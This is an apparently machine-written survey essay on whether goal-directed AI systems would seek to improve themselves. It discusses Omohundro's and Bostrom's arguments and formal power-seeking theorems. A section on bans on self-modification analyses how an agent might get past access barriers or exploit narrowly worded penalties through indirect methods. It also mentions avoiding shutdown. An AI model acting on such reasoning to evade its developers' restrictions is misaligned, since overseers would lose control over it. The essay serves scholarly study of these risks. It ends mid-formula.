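# Self-Improvement as an Instrumental Goal of AI Systems

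## What counts as an agent improving itself

Self-improvement as an instrumental goal is the idea that an AI system with almost any aim would have reason to make itself more capable, because a more capable system is more likely to achieve the aim. Suppose a program has a hundred hours of computer time to find proofs of mathematical theorems. It could start searching at once, or it could spend the first twenty hours rewriting its own search routine. If the new routine ran twice as fast, the remaining eighty hours would do the work of 160. The aim of finding proofs would then give the program reason to choose the rewrite, even if it didn't value speed for its own sake.

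The expectation that machines would improve themselves is as old as the field of AI. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) listed self-improvement among seven aspects of the problem and said that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it, but gave no reason. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a system with a goal will usually have reason to improve itself, because doing so would help it achieve that goal. Whether they are right depends partly on what "self-improvement" means, and researchers now use the term for things as different as a chatbot correcting its draft and an AI system doing AI research.

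### Agents and their goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a broader definition from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, under which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. The paper's own notion of "functional agency" has further requirements, including some representation of how actions lead to outcomes. A system needs at least that much to have self-improvement as a goal. A thermostat, for example, cannot compare a future with a better sensor to one without it.

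An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. For the program above, proofs are the final goal and a faster search routine is an instrumental one. An instrumental goal is convergent if it would serve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Two systems can share a convergent goal and still need different upgrades. The program and a delivery robot both have a reason to get better at whatever their goals demand, but a faster proof search is no use to the robot.

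Much of the theory describes goals with a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. An agent with a utility function $U$ ranks each action $a$ by its expected utility, the average of $U$ over the possible outcomes $o$, weighted by how probable the action makes them:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose $U$ counts proofs, and the program expects to find five in a hundred hours of searching. The rewrite would take twenty of those hours, and the program gives it an 80 per cent chance of doubling its speed. The program would then find eight proofs if the rewrite succeeds and four if it fails. The expected utility of rewriting first is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, against 5 for starting the search at once.

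Most current AI agents run on a language model, a neural network that produces text. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs score better on some measure. The model is surrounded by a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions so it can work on a task over many steps.

### The forms self-improvement takes

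An agent improves itself when it changes itself in a way that makes it better at achieving its goals. Some computer viruses constantly rewrite their own code to escape detection, but *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classes this as self-modification rather than self-improvement, because the underlying algorithm stays the same.

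Whether a change improves an agent depends on the standard used to judge it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) ties that standard to an evaluator, meaning any mechanism that scores a candidate, such as a test suite or a human rater. For an agent with a goal, the standard can be how well it achieves that goal. This deals with a difficulty Yampolskiy raised about general-purpose software, where an update may raise performance in one domain and lower it in another, making it hard to say whether the software improved overall. For example, if a program's goal is to prove the theorems on a list, an update that makes it faster at algebra and slower at geometry is an improvement if the program can now prove more of those theorems.

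For agents built on language models, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put a definition into symbols. They write the agent at time $t$ as a pair, $\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the scaffold, which consists of instructions, memory, tools and control logic. One step of improvement is then

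$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(\mathcal{A}_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t,\ \mathcal{C}_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the behaviour that weights and scaffold jointly produce, and $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of tasks at hand. $\mathcal{E}$ is whatever the agent does on those tasks that yields a usable signal, such as a record of failed proof attempts or a proposed edit to its own instructions. The update rule $\mathcal{U}$ turns that signal into a lasting change in $\theta$ or $\Sigma$. Working state that an agent builds during a task and discards afterwards does not count.

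By that standard, thinking longer is not self-improvement, because an hour's reflection leaves the agent itself unchanged. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes "local improvement", meaning changes that vanish when the episode ends. The broader definition seems better for studying motive, because the agent faces the same kind of choice with temporary changes as with lasting ones, which is whether to spend time now for a better result later. The value of computation measures that tradeoff as the expected gain in the quality of a decision from thinking longer, minus the loss from the delay.

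| Form | What changes | The proof program's version |
|---|---|---|
| Learning facts | What the agent knows | It reads a library of known theorems |
| Gaining skill | How well it uses what it knows | It practises on solved problems and drops dead ends sooner |
| Thinking longer | Nothing that lasts | It gives a stubborn lemma another hour |
| Getting more hardware | Computing power and memory | It moves to a machine with ten times the processors |
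| Rewriting code | The scaffold or other program text | It replaces its search routine |
| Changing weights | The numbers inside the neural network | It retrains the network that ranks candidate steps |
| Building a successor | Which system carries on the goal | It writes a new prover and hands over the task |

The rows of the table overlap because, as Ren and colleagues point out, a language-model agent can store the same skill as a tool, an instruction, a memory entry or a change in its weights. Two broader terms each apply to more than one row. Cognitive self-modification is self-improvement in which an agent directly alters the machinery of its own thinking, such as its code, weights or memory. Capacity to think is the computing power, time and memory an agent can use for reasoning.

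Recursive self-improvement is self-improvement that also raises the ability to make further improvements. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) suggests checking whether the retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. A faster search routine passes this test if the program also uses it to look for better routines, but not if the program uses it only on theorems. A change that passes may still lead to little further improvement. Yampolskiy imagines a program that optimises code for speed and is run on its own source. The first pass might yield a 20 per cent gain, the next 3 per cent, and after a few more the gains stop. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (July 2026) reserves the strong sense of the term for systems that improve their underlying capability to improve, and judges that no deployed system has convincingly done so. The claim that self-improvement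 is an instrumental goal does not depend on recursion, because a single doubling of speed is useful even if it leads to no further improvement.

### Resources, goals, developers and training loops

Gathering resources is one of several things that look like self-improvement and need separate treatment. Bostrom lists resource acquisition separately from cognitive enhancement and better technology. His account of technology suggests where to draw the line, since better technology gets more valued output from the same inputs, whereas resources are more inputs. Money in an account doesn't change the agent, but computing hardware is harder to classify because an agent can reason with it. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, counts better hardware as capability enhancement, along with better software and a better model of the world. Yampolskiy grants that extra memory raises performance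 but denies that buying it is recursive, which would require the system to engineer a faster type of memory. A workable rule is that a resource becomes self-improvement once it adds to the agent's capacity to think. Under this rule, the proof program was only gathering resources while it earned money to rent processors, and it began improving itself when it ran on them.

An agent can also change its goals. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books at the suggestion of a malicious arsonist. The agent may become very good at arson, but the change is a disaster by its earlier goal. That goal is the right measure because an agent deciding whether to alter itself has only its present goals to decide with. Goal preservation, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged while changing in other ways, is therefore a separate aim from becoming more capable. The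 two aims can favour different choices. Bostrom notes that an agent might serve its old goal by adopting a new final goal of honouring its commitments, because others will then trust it and deal with it.

When developers install a faster search routine, the program improves but does not improve itself. Yampolskiy considers human scientists who use increasingly good software to build increasingly good AI, and he does not call this self-improvement as long as the scientists themselves stay the same. Much current work falls between that arrangement and a system that does everything alone. Chen and colleagues sort methods by who validates each change. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, an automatic signal drives the improvement and people audit the results.

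A training loop is the hardest of these to distinguish from an agent improving itself. In self-play, a system supplies its own opponent, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its weights based on the results. Ren and colleagues count this as self-improvement because the system's own behaviour generates the data. Their usage is reasonable for a survey of techniques, but it doesn't take motive into account. The player picks moves to win the current game, and it would have every reason to make the same moves if the weight updates were switched off. The proof program, by contrast, would have no reason to write a new search routine if it learned that the routine would never run.

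The process of improvement may not require an agent. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report Eric Drexler's view that as AI tools do more of the work of AI research and development, that process could become superhumanly intelligent without any component that plans towards a goal.

A third kind of case is a system instructed to improve itself. It aims at improvement, but only because someone assigned it that aim, so when it rewrites its code it demonstrates an ability rather than an instrumental motive. An agent that rewrites its code when someone asked only for proofs does give evidence of that motive. Omohundro and Bostrom predict this unrequested kind of improvement.

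### Where the agent ends

Under the definition, an agent makes a change "in itself", which many formal models of rational choice cannot represent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. He can press buttons, but he treats the brain he plays with as fixed. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same kind of parts, so she can also alter her own mind. However, nothing like Alexei's controller marks the boundary between her and her surroundings.

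Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the line between an agent and its environment is always partly a matter of choice. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick. It makes sense to treat the stick as part of the person for some activities and as part of the world for others. This is why note-taking, calculators and copies are hard cases. With the expert and the successor, the difficulty is instead whose goals the other system serves.

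If the proof program writes useful lemmas to a file and consults the file in later searches, then by Ren and colleagues' formula it has improved itself, because memory is part of the scaffold. Scratch work that it deletes at the end of the task makes no lasting change. The same question arises for people. Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* that the mind can extend beyond the skull. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and records in a notebook what others would memorize. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him and trusts what it contains. On that view, Otto improves himself by writing things down, though a critic who thinks the mind is confined to the head would say that he has improved his surroundings.

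Whether buying a calculator counts as self-improvement may also depend on how it is used. The philosopher Brie Gertler, summarising the argument, writes that if someone always keeps a calculator clipped to her and consistently uses it, it might be part of her cognitive processing. There is much less reason to say this of a calculator borrowed for one sum.

An agent has the same reason to get a calculator whether or not the calculator counts as part of it. But where the boundary is drawn affects how strong the general claim that "agents will improve themselves" is. If every useful tool counts as part of the agent, the claim comes close to "agents will use tools", which hardly anyone would dispute. It becomes contentious when it concerns an agent's code, its weights or the hardware it runs on.

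Hiring an expert is better described as a substitute for self-improvement. Bostrom observes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. The expert also has her own goals and can quit. If the expert is instead a specialised model that the proof program can call at any time, and that has no aims beyond answering, it is closer to the calculator.

An agent that runs a hundred copies of itself does not make any single copy smarter. Everitt and colleagues describe copies on additional machines as subagents, which an agent creates to help with its task. On that description, the copies are helpers rather than part of the agent. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that when identical programs have identical experiences, it is unclear what "yourself" refers to, since one can draw the boundary around a single copy or around all of them. Bostrom suggests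 that for software that is easy to duplicate, it may sometimes be better to tell agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A hundred copies with the same final goal would then be one agent with a hundred times the hardware. How much the extra hardware helps depends on the problem. Copies can try different approaches at the same time, but they help little with a proof in which each step depends on the one before.

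An agent that trains a better system to replace itself can count as improving itself, even though the original may not survive. The definition deliberately uses "successor" for both the system that exists after a self-modification and a new system the agent builds to carry on its goals. Yampolskiy notes that a program which keeps improving itself may end up with most of its source code replaced, and he asks what "self" could then refer to. Demski and Garrabrant go further, arguing that to an agent inside its world, a future self is just another part of the environment, and that building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same over time. Whether a replacement counts as self-improvement therefore depends on whether it serves the original's goals. If a new theorem prover works through the old prover's list of theorems, the old one has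 improved itself in every sense that bears on its motives, but if the developers use the new prover for weather forecasting instead, they have a better system and the old prover has gained nothing.

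## The argument that agents pursuing goals have reason to improve themselves

A good move helps a chess robot in one game, but a better way of searching for moves helps it in every later game. AI researcher Steve Omohundro of Self-Aware Systems based his argument for self-improvement on this difference. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he claims that any system acting rationally will want to improve itself, and that his conclusions therefore apply to all AIs. He repeated the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008.

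### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro gives the robot a utility function that counts the games it wins, including games far in the future. Nobody has told it to improve itself, but it can change its own software and hardware as well as act on the chessboard, and Omohundro (2008) points out that some of these changes would help it meet its goals over its entire future. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that the robot spends resources once to discover and install a more efficient search algorithm and then benefits for the rest of its life, so it gains most by making the change early.

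Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 more games and to win half of them. A brilliant move adds at most one win, while rewriting its search routine to raise its winning rate from 50 to 55 per cent adds 500 wins over those games.

Errors last just as long. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the rewrite has a fault that would make the robot lose every game from then on. If it makes the rewrite, it can expect 0.9 × 5,500 + 0.1 × 0 = 4,950 wins, fewer than the 5,000 it would expect if it left itself alone. Now suppose it can give up 200 games to study its own code and find out for certain whether the rewrite is sound. It can then expect 0.9 × 5,390 + 0.1 × 4,900 = 5,341 wins. In this example, the rewrite is worth making only if the robot studies itself first.

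Omohundro draws the same conclusion for AI systems in general. A system without a good model of itself would be strongly motivated to build one, so he expects almost all AIs to seek self-knowledge along with self-improvement. He adds that the system would also want to write its goals down clearly, because its future versions will modify themselves too and might lose a goal that is only implicit in a complicated algorithm.

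His 2007 talk also has a rule for deciding which part to improve. An agent should divide its resources among its parts so that a little more of the resource would add equally to expected utility wherever it went. If $r_i$ is the amount of memory that part $i$ receives, the best division satisfies

$$\frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_1} = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_2} = \dots = \frac{\partial EU}{\partial r_n}$$

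If another gigabyte of memory would add three wins when used for openings and eight when used for endgames, the robot should move memory from openings to endgames. Omohundro applies the same rule to what a system remembers. It should keep what it learned from meeting a tiger, but it can improve itself by deleting the memory of an experience that will never recur.

The claim broadened over time. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. It treats better algorithms as a matter of efficiency. By 2013 self-improvement had its own heading, and Omohundro predicted there that autonomous systems would ultimately be motivated to redesign themselves completely. The chess example supports the earlier, narrower claim better. A robot can estimate fairly well how much a faster search would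 improve its results, but the more of itself it replaces, the less it can rely on its knowledge of how it currently works.

### Bostrom's version

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a shorter argument in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that several instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better technology, more resources and cognitive enhancement, by which he means improvements in rationality and intelligence. These improvements tend to produce better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals.

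He expects agents to value many kinds of information for similar reasons, and here there is a standard measure. The value of a piece of information $I$ is the expected utility of the best decision made with it, minus the expected utility of the best decision made without it:

$$V(I) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\max_a EU(a \mid I)\Big] - \max_a EU(a)$$

In the usual models, the value of information is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it has learned. The value is zero if the information would never change a decision. The same reasoning applies to intelligence. If a chess robot already wins every game against the opponents it will meet, a deeper search changes none of its results and has no value to it.

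Bostrom allows more exceptions than Omohundro. His most vivid example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also have a final goal that involves not knowing certain facts, or might do better in negotiations if others can see that it doesn't know something.

Omohundro and Bostrom also differ over how thoroughly an agent would remove its own irrationality. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. This person could drive in circles forever, burning fuel and gaining nothing. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for all such weaknesses in itself, including ones that nothing has yet exposed. Bostrom considers an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability, so that a bookmaker could sell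 it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. He argues that an agent who never expects to meet such a bookmaker has little reason to correct its beliefs, and may save effort by leaving them alone. Omohundro says the incentive applies only if the repair doesn't take too many resources, which brings his view closer to Bostrom's.

Bostrom's strongest claim is that an agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if it met two conditions. Its final goals must be fairly unbounded, meaning that it can nearly always use more of whatever it is after, and it must be in a position to become the first superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom argues that such an agent might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future according to its preferences. An agent calculating the digits of pi could meet both conditions. A robot that wants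 to win one tournament has a bounded goal, and a robot with many equally capable rivals can't gain a decisive lead. Bostrom's argument still gives cognitive enhancement some value for agents like these in many cases, but it doesn't show that the value is large.

### The premises

Both versions depend on roughly the same five premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by the results it expects, including results that come later.
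2. Some of the actions open to it would make it more capable.
3. Greater capability would help it achieve its final goal.
4. The gain would be greater than the cost.
5. The agent recognises that all this is so.

The third premise requires a goal that leaves room for improvement, and researchers disagree about how many goals do. The fourth requires the gain from self-improvement to exceed everything the agent gives up for it, including what else it could have done with the time. The remaining three concern the kind of system the agent is, and an agent can fail to meet them even if more capability would greatly help it achieve its goal.

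### Systems that answer one question at a time

The argument doesn't apply to a question-answering system that runs a fixed procedure to produce each answer, however good its answers are. Such a system never compares the results of different actions.

Suppose instead that the system compares several candidate answers and returns the one it expects to be most accurate. It now chooses by expected results, but its goal covers only the present answer, so it has no reason to make a change that would improve only its next ten thousand answers. The argument from lasting gains therefore needs a condition similar to one in Bostrom's argument for self-preservation, which assumes an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future.

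Whether a system has reason to improve itself depends more on how far ahead it plans than on how many questions it gets. If someone asks a system to prove a hard theorem and gives it a week and a computer, it has time to build a better search routine and use it before the answer is due. The improvement is useful even though the system's goal ends with that one answer. A system that answers ten thousand short questions does not necessarily plan across them. It would do so only if its goal included accuracy over the whole series and it could act now in ways that affect later answers.

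Omohundro responds to the worry that many AI systems are not planners of this kind. In his 2007 talk, he argues that self-improvement removes irrationality from a system whatever its original design, so all such systems end up maximising expected utility. This argument would be circular if it had to explain why a system plans at all, since a system that never weighs consequences has no reason to begin improving itself. His 2008 paper starts more carefully, with parts of an irrational system that already weigh consequences in a roughly rational way and try to extend their rationality. That may describe how a poor planner becomes a better one, but it doesn't explain how a fixed question-answering procedure would start improving itself.

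### Whether the agent can act on itself

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the European research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects to Omohundro mainly on the grounds that an ordinary chess program can plan many moves ahead and still have no action available that would improve it. The program's goal has meaning only within the search space its programmers define, which is the set of positions and moves it considers. More computing power lets the program search that space more deeply, but the post argues that it makes no sense to suppose the program would start looking for ways to win outside chess.

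The objection is right about ordinary chess programs. They cannot choose to rewrite their search routines as a move, so the second premise fails. But Omohundro's robot is different because its utility function counts games won in the world, and it can consider anything that might affect that number. Responsible Intelligent Systems anticipates this answer and says it begs the question. The post grants that a chess algorithm whose strategies extended beyond the game would find the tactics Omohundro describes. It compares this to teaching chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, and says nobody should be surprised if the drone later kills its opponent.

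The two sides agree about what a system with wide enough options would find, but disagree about whether Omohundro may assume such a system. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to take the assumption seriously. It notes that any agent that is part of its environment and has versatile means of acting on it can in principle modify itself, for example by changing its source code. A system that can write and run arbitrary programs on the machine that stores its own code can already do this, unless something blocks it. Making a chess system a stronger player would not give it this ability if its only outputs are chess moves.

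### What the agent must know about itself

Omohundro says that a complete redesign would require a precise model of the system's current design, especially its utility function. Smaller improvements require less. The chess robot can see the benefit of renting a faster processor knowing only that it runs on a processor and that faster ones search more positions per minute. But it must understand its search routine to rewrite it. If its skill lies in the weights of a neural network, it could read every weight and still be unable to predict how changing some of them would affect its play.

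An agent that knows little about itself can still set out to learn more, but only if it suspects that there is something useful to find. A robot whose model of the world includes boards, pieces and opponents, but not the robot itself, has no reason to investigate itself. Everitt and colleagues expect agents to become more likely to learn that they can modify themselves as they become more intelligent, and Bostrom says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. If they are right, the agents least likely to notice that they could improve themselves are the weakest ones, which may have the most room to improve.

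An agent's beliefs about itself can also be wrong, and it chooses whether to attempt a rewrite based on those beliefs, whether or not the rewrite would actually serve its goal. The robot might spend a month on a rewrite that it wrongly expects to help, or ignore an easy one because it underestimates the gain.

### Having a reason, having a drive and acting

Suppose the robot would win more games if it rewrote its search routine, but the rewrite takes an hour and a tournament starts in five minutes. The robot has a reason to do the rewrite, but a stronger reason to turn up and play. If the tournament is a month away and the rewrite is clearly the best use of the time, the robot still might not do it, because it may not have thought of it, may have miscalculated the gain, or may be unable to carry it out.

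An agent may have a reason to improve itself, have more reason to do that than anything else, or actually do it, and each of these conclusions needs more support than the one before. The first follows if an available improvement would serve the agent's goal. The second also requires counting the costs and comparing the improvement with everything else the agent could do. The third requires, in addition, that the agent recognises all this, follows its own best judgement and is able to make the change. Bostrom's statement of his thesis goes from the first to something close to the third in a single sentence. He writes that certain instrumental values would increase an agent's chances of success, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." The step is reasonable for the superintelligent agents he mainly has in mind, since they would rarely overlook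 a good option, but it is much less secure for an agent of ordinary ability. Even for superintelligence, Bostrom claims to predict only that an agent would pursue such values. He thinks its specific actions could be hard to foresee, because it might find ways of pursuing them that don't occur to people.

Omohundro's word "drive" makes the three conclusions harder to keep apart. Omohundro defines drives in terms of behaviour, as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom objects that the word suggests a psychological pull. He points out that most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, because filing saves them trouble that would interfere with their other aims, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do so.

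The difference matters when circumstances change. An urge can persist when acting on it would do no good, as hunger does in a patient who must not eat before an operation, but an instrumental reason disappears as soon as the action stops serving the goal. If the tax office abolished returns, people would stop filing them and feel no urge to continue. Similarly, a chess robot that could gain nothing from a better search routine would have no urge to acquire one.

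### Whether a ban on self-modification would hold

Omohundro doubts that forbidding self-improvement would prevent its risks. A designer could put a barrier around the system, for instance by denying it access to its own code, or make it feel what he calls revulsion at the idea of changing itself. He argues that some changes would still help the system achieve its goals, so an intelligent system will look for ways around either restriction. He calls trying to stop such systems from improving themselves "a hopeless task" and recommends giving them good goals instead.

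For external barriers, the claim follows from the premises under two conditions. First, the improvement must be worth the effort of getting past the barrier. The robot in the example has no concern for the barrier itself, so it would treat a locked file as an obstacle, like a strong opponent. Getting past the lock would still take effort, though. Omohundro says that the system would make every effort if the potential gain were large enough, so it might leave some barriers alone. Second, the system must be capable of getting past the barrier. *Chaining the evil genie*, a forum post about constraints on AI in general, argues that developers can keep adding constraints until beating them takes far more ability than early general-purpose AI systems are likely to have. The post considers the objection that an AI's abilities might grow so quickly that it soon passes this level. That objection is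 weaker than usual when the constraint is a ban on self-improvement, because the system would have to get past the barrier before it could use self-improvement to become more capable. However, developers could still raise its abilities themselves, and the barrier might not hold against the more capable version.

A built-in aversion to self-modification is a more contentious case. Omohundro's prediction assumes that the system's goals give the ban itself no weight, or too little. If an agent's final goal includes not modifying itself, breaking the ban is a loss by its own standard, and it has no more reason to seek a way round the ban than the chess robot has to seek a way to lose. Bostrom allows for something similar when he discusses technology. He notes that even an unopposed superintelligence might not develop a technology if it has a final value requiring it to abstain.

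Omohundro's own statements are consistent with this reply. In his 2007 talk he says that agents will follow their drives "unless there is an explicit payoff for them not to." He also wants to prevent theft and violence by adding "prosocial" terms to a system's utility function. If one term can stop a robot from stealing computers, it is not obvious why another couldn't stop it from rewriting its code. He does say that systems whose goals have built-in limits on resource use will always "feel the pressure" to acquire more. But Bostrom's point about drives applies here. If the limit really is part of what the agent wants, the agent has no separate urge to exceed it.

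Omohundro's argument can still apply if a penalty on self-improvement is worded to cover only some ways of improving. Suppose the robot's developers subtract 600 from its utility if it rewrites its own code, while a rewrite would bring 500 extra wins. The robot would end up 100 worse off, so it leaves its code alone. But if it could get the same 500 wins by an indirect method that the penalty doesn't cover, and that method lowered its utility by 50, it would end up 450 better off. The penalty changes which method the robot prefers, but the robot still has a reason to improve. Now suppose the developers apply the penalty to any increase in playing strength, however the robot obtains it. The indirect method would then leave it 150 worse off, so it would have no reason to try.

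The penalty must also be larger than the expected gain to deter the robot. If the robot expected to play 100,000 games instead of 10,000, the same rewrite would bring 5,000 extra wins, and a penalty of 600 would no longer be enough. A fixed penalty is least reliable in Bostrom's special case, where the agent's goals are fairly unbounded and a decisive advantage is within reach, because the gain could be enormous. The developers could make the penalty larger than any possible gain, but then a ban that is too broad becomes a serious problem. A robot that remembers its past games changes itself a little each time it plays, so if the ban covers those changes, its best option is never to play chess.

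Omohundro grants that an internal restriction might hold if its designers formulate it extremely carefully. He and his critics can therefore agree that an agent would respect a restriction that its goals fully support, but still disagree about whether anyone could write one that rules out the dangerous changes and permits ordinary learning.

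## Whether the argument holds for most possible goals

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis covers "a wide range of final goals", but counting goals cannot show how wide that range is. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves that whenever two actions differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each action. A claim about most goals therefore needs a measure, which is a rule that gives each group of possible goals a share of the total.

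The choice of measure can reverse the answer. Suppose a robot stands at zero on a track marked from −100 to 100 and has ten days to move. Each day it can move one mark left or right, or stay still. On the first day it can instead improve itself, so that each later step covers ten marks.

| What the robot's random goal concerns | Chance that improving first is better |
|---|---|
| Finishing as near as possible to some mark | 85 per cent |
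| The exact mark where it finishes, each with its own random value | 43 per cent |
| The whole ten-day history, each with its own random value | 25 per cent |

Suppose the robot wants to finish near one particular mark, with every mark equally likely. Improving first is better for 170 of the 201 marks, starting at once is better for 18, and the other 13 are ties. The 18 are close to zero, where ten-mark steps would miss them. But if every mark has a random value unrelated to its neighbours' values, being able to travel farther doesn't help. The robot can finish on 21 different marks by starting at once and on only 19 by improving first. And if it has a random preference about every detail of the ten days, improving is one of four equally promising ways to spend the first day.

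### Agents that gain from resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, avoid the need for a measure by working out which goals make an agent want more resources. They divide the universe into regions. What the agent can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and its actions can use up or produce resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total.

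Their main theorem is about a region the agent doesn't care about. Suppose that some plan there returns all the resources it borrows and yields extra, as solar panels eventually repay the energy it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy includes some resource-producing action in that region. The result also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region, provided that

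$$U_{\text{with}} > U_{\text{without}} + \Delta u$$

where $U_{\text{with}}$ and $U_{\text{without}}$ are what it can achieve elsewhere with and without the extra resources, and $\Delta u$ is the most that the region's own state could matter to it. If the resources would raise the total elsewhere from 100 to 130, the agent takes them if $\Delta u$ is 20. If $\Delta u$ is 40, the theorem doesn't settle what it does.

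A rewrite that takes a program twenty hours and doubles its speed looks like a plan of this kind. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model represents "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, because it places the agent outside the world it acts on. They suggest an agent that can normally act only once every hundred turns, but more often if it has certain resources. This example captures the value of speed but not of better judgement, since the agent in the model already finds the best strategy available.

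### A decision tree with more end states

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) measures how many goals favour one action over another. Its agents move between states and collect a reward in each one. The paper starts from any reward function and considers every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. It defines an action as tending to be optimal if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the alternative.

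For example, suppose an agent can start work at once, which leads to end state A, or improve itself first, which lets it choose between end states B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 4 and 0 to the three end states.

| A | B | C | Best choice if delay costs nothing | Best choice if delay cuts the reward to 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0 | Start at once | Start at once |
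| 10 | 0 | 4 | Start at once | Start at once |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | Improve first | Start at once |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | Improve first | Start at once |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Improve first | Improve first |
| 0 | 4 | 10 | Improve first | Improve first |

When delay does not reduce the reward, improving is better under four of the six assignments. Turner and colleagues prove this kind of result by swapping rewards. For any reward function that makes A the best end state, exchanging the rewards of A and B gives one that makes improving best, so the functions that favour starting at once can never be in the majority. Improving is also best when the third end state has the highest reward, so it is better under most assignments. In general, if improving leads to $k$ end states, starting at once leads to $m$ others, and every ranking of them is equally likely, the chance that improving is better is $k/(k+m)$.

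The authors define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent can expect to do from there, averaged over possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can collect over time from $s$, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, sets how much of a reward's value remains after each step of delay. The formula leaves out the reward for $s$ itself, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If only the end states give rewards, A has a power of about 4.7, the average of 10, 4 and 0. The state the agent reaches by improving has a power of 8, because from there it can take the better of B and C.

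*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the majority can be larger than the original theorem guaranteed. In one toy environment, the guaranteed minimum share of reassignments that favour avoiding shutdown rises from half to three-quarters.

These theorems apply to self-improvement only if three conditions hold. First, the options after improving must include a copy of the options the agent would have if it started on its goal at once, meaning the same set under different labels. Second, the delay must carry no penalty, as the last column of the table shows. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states the result about larger sets of end states for agents that maximise their average reward, which a temporary delay doesn't affect. Third, the improvement must change what the agent can do.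 An optimal policy already makes the best use of the options it has, so thinking better helps only if it opens new ones.

The new end states must also differ in ways that might matter to the agent's goals. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines adding a "Dreamland" to an agent's environment, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. By the counting rule, most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. If that is right, developers could neutralise a dangerous agent by telling it about Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do. The same objection would apply to an upgrade that opened a thousand trivially different end states.

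### Gallow's random desires

Gallow starts where he thinks convergence theorists do, with a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. He assigns every possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires and imposes three conditions. Every world has the same expected number, each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected number as below it, and learning how much Sia likes one world gives no information about how much she likes another.

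When Sia makes a single choice between two actions, these conditions make her equally likely to prefer either. Any set of desires is as likely as the set with her likes and dislikes swapped, and swapping them reverses her preference. So if one of the actions is to enhance her own cognition, she is as likely to prefer the other action as to prefer that one.

With three or more actions, the odds can be uneven. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected utility of an action $A$ has the standard deviation

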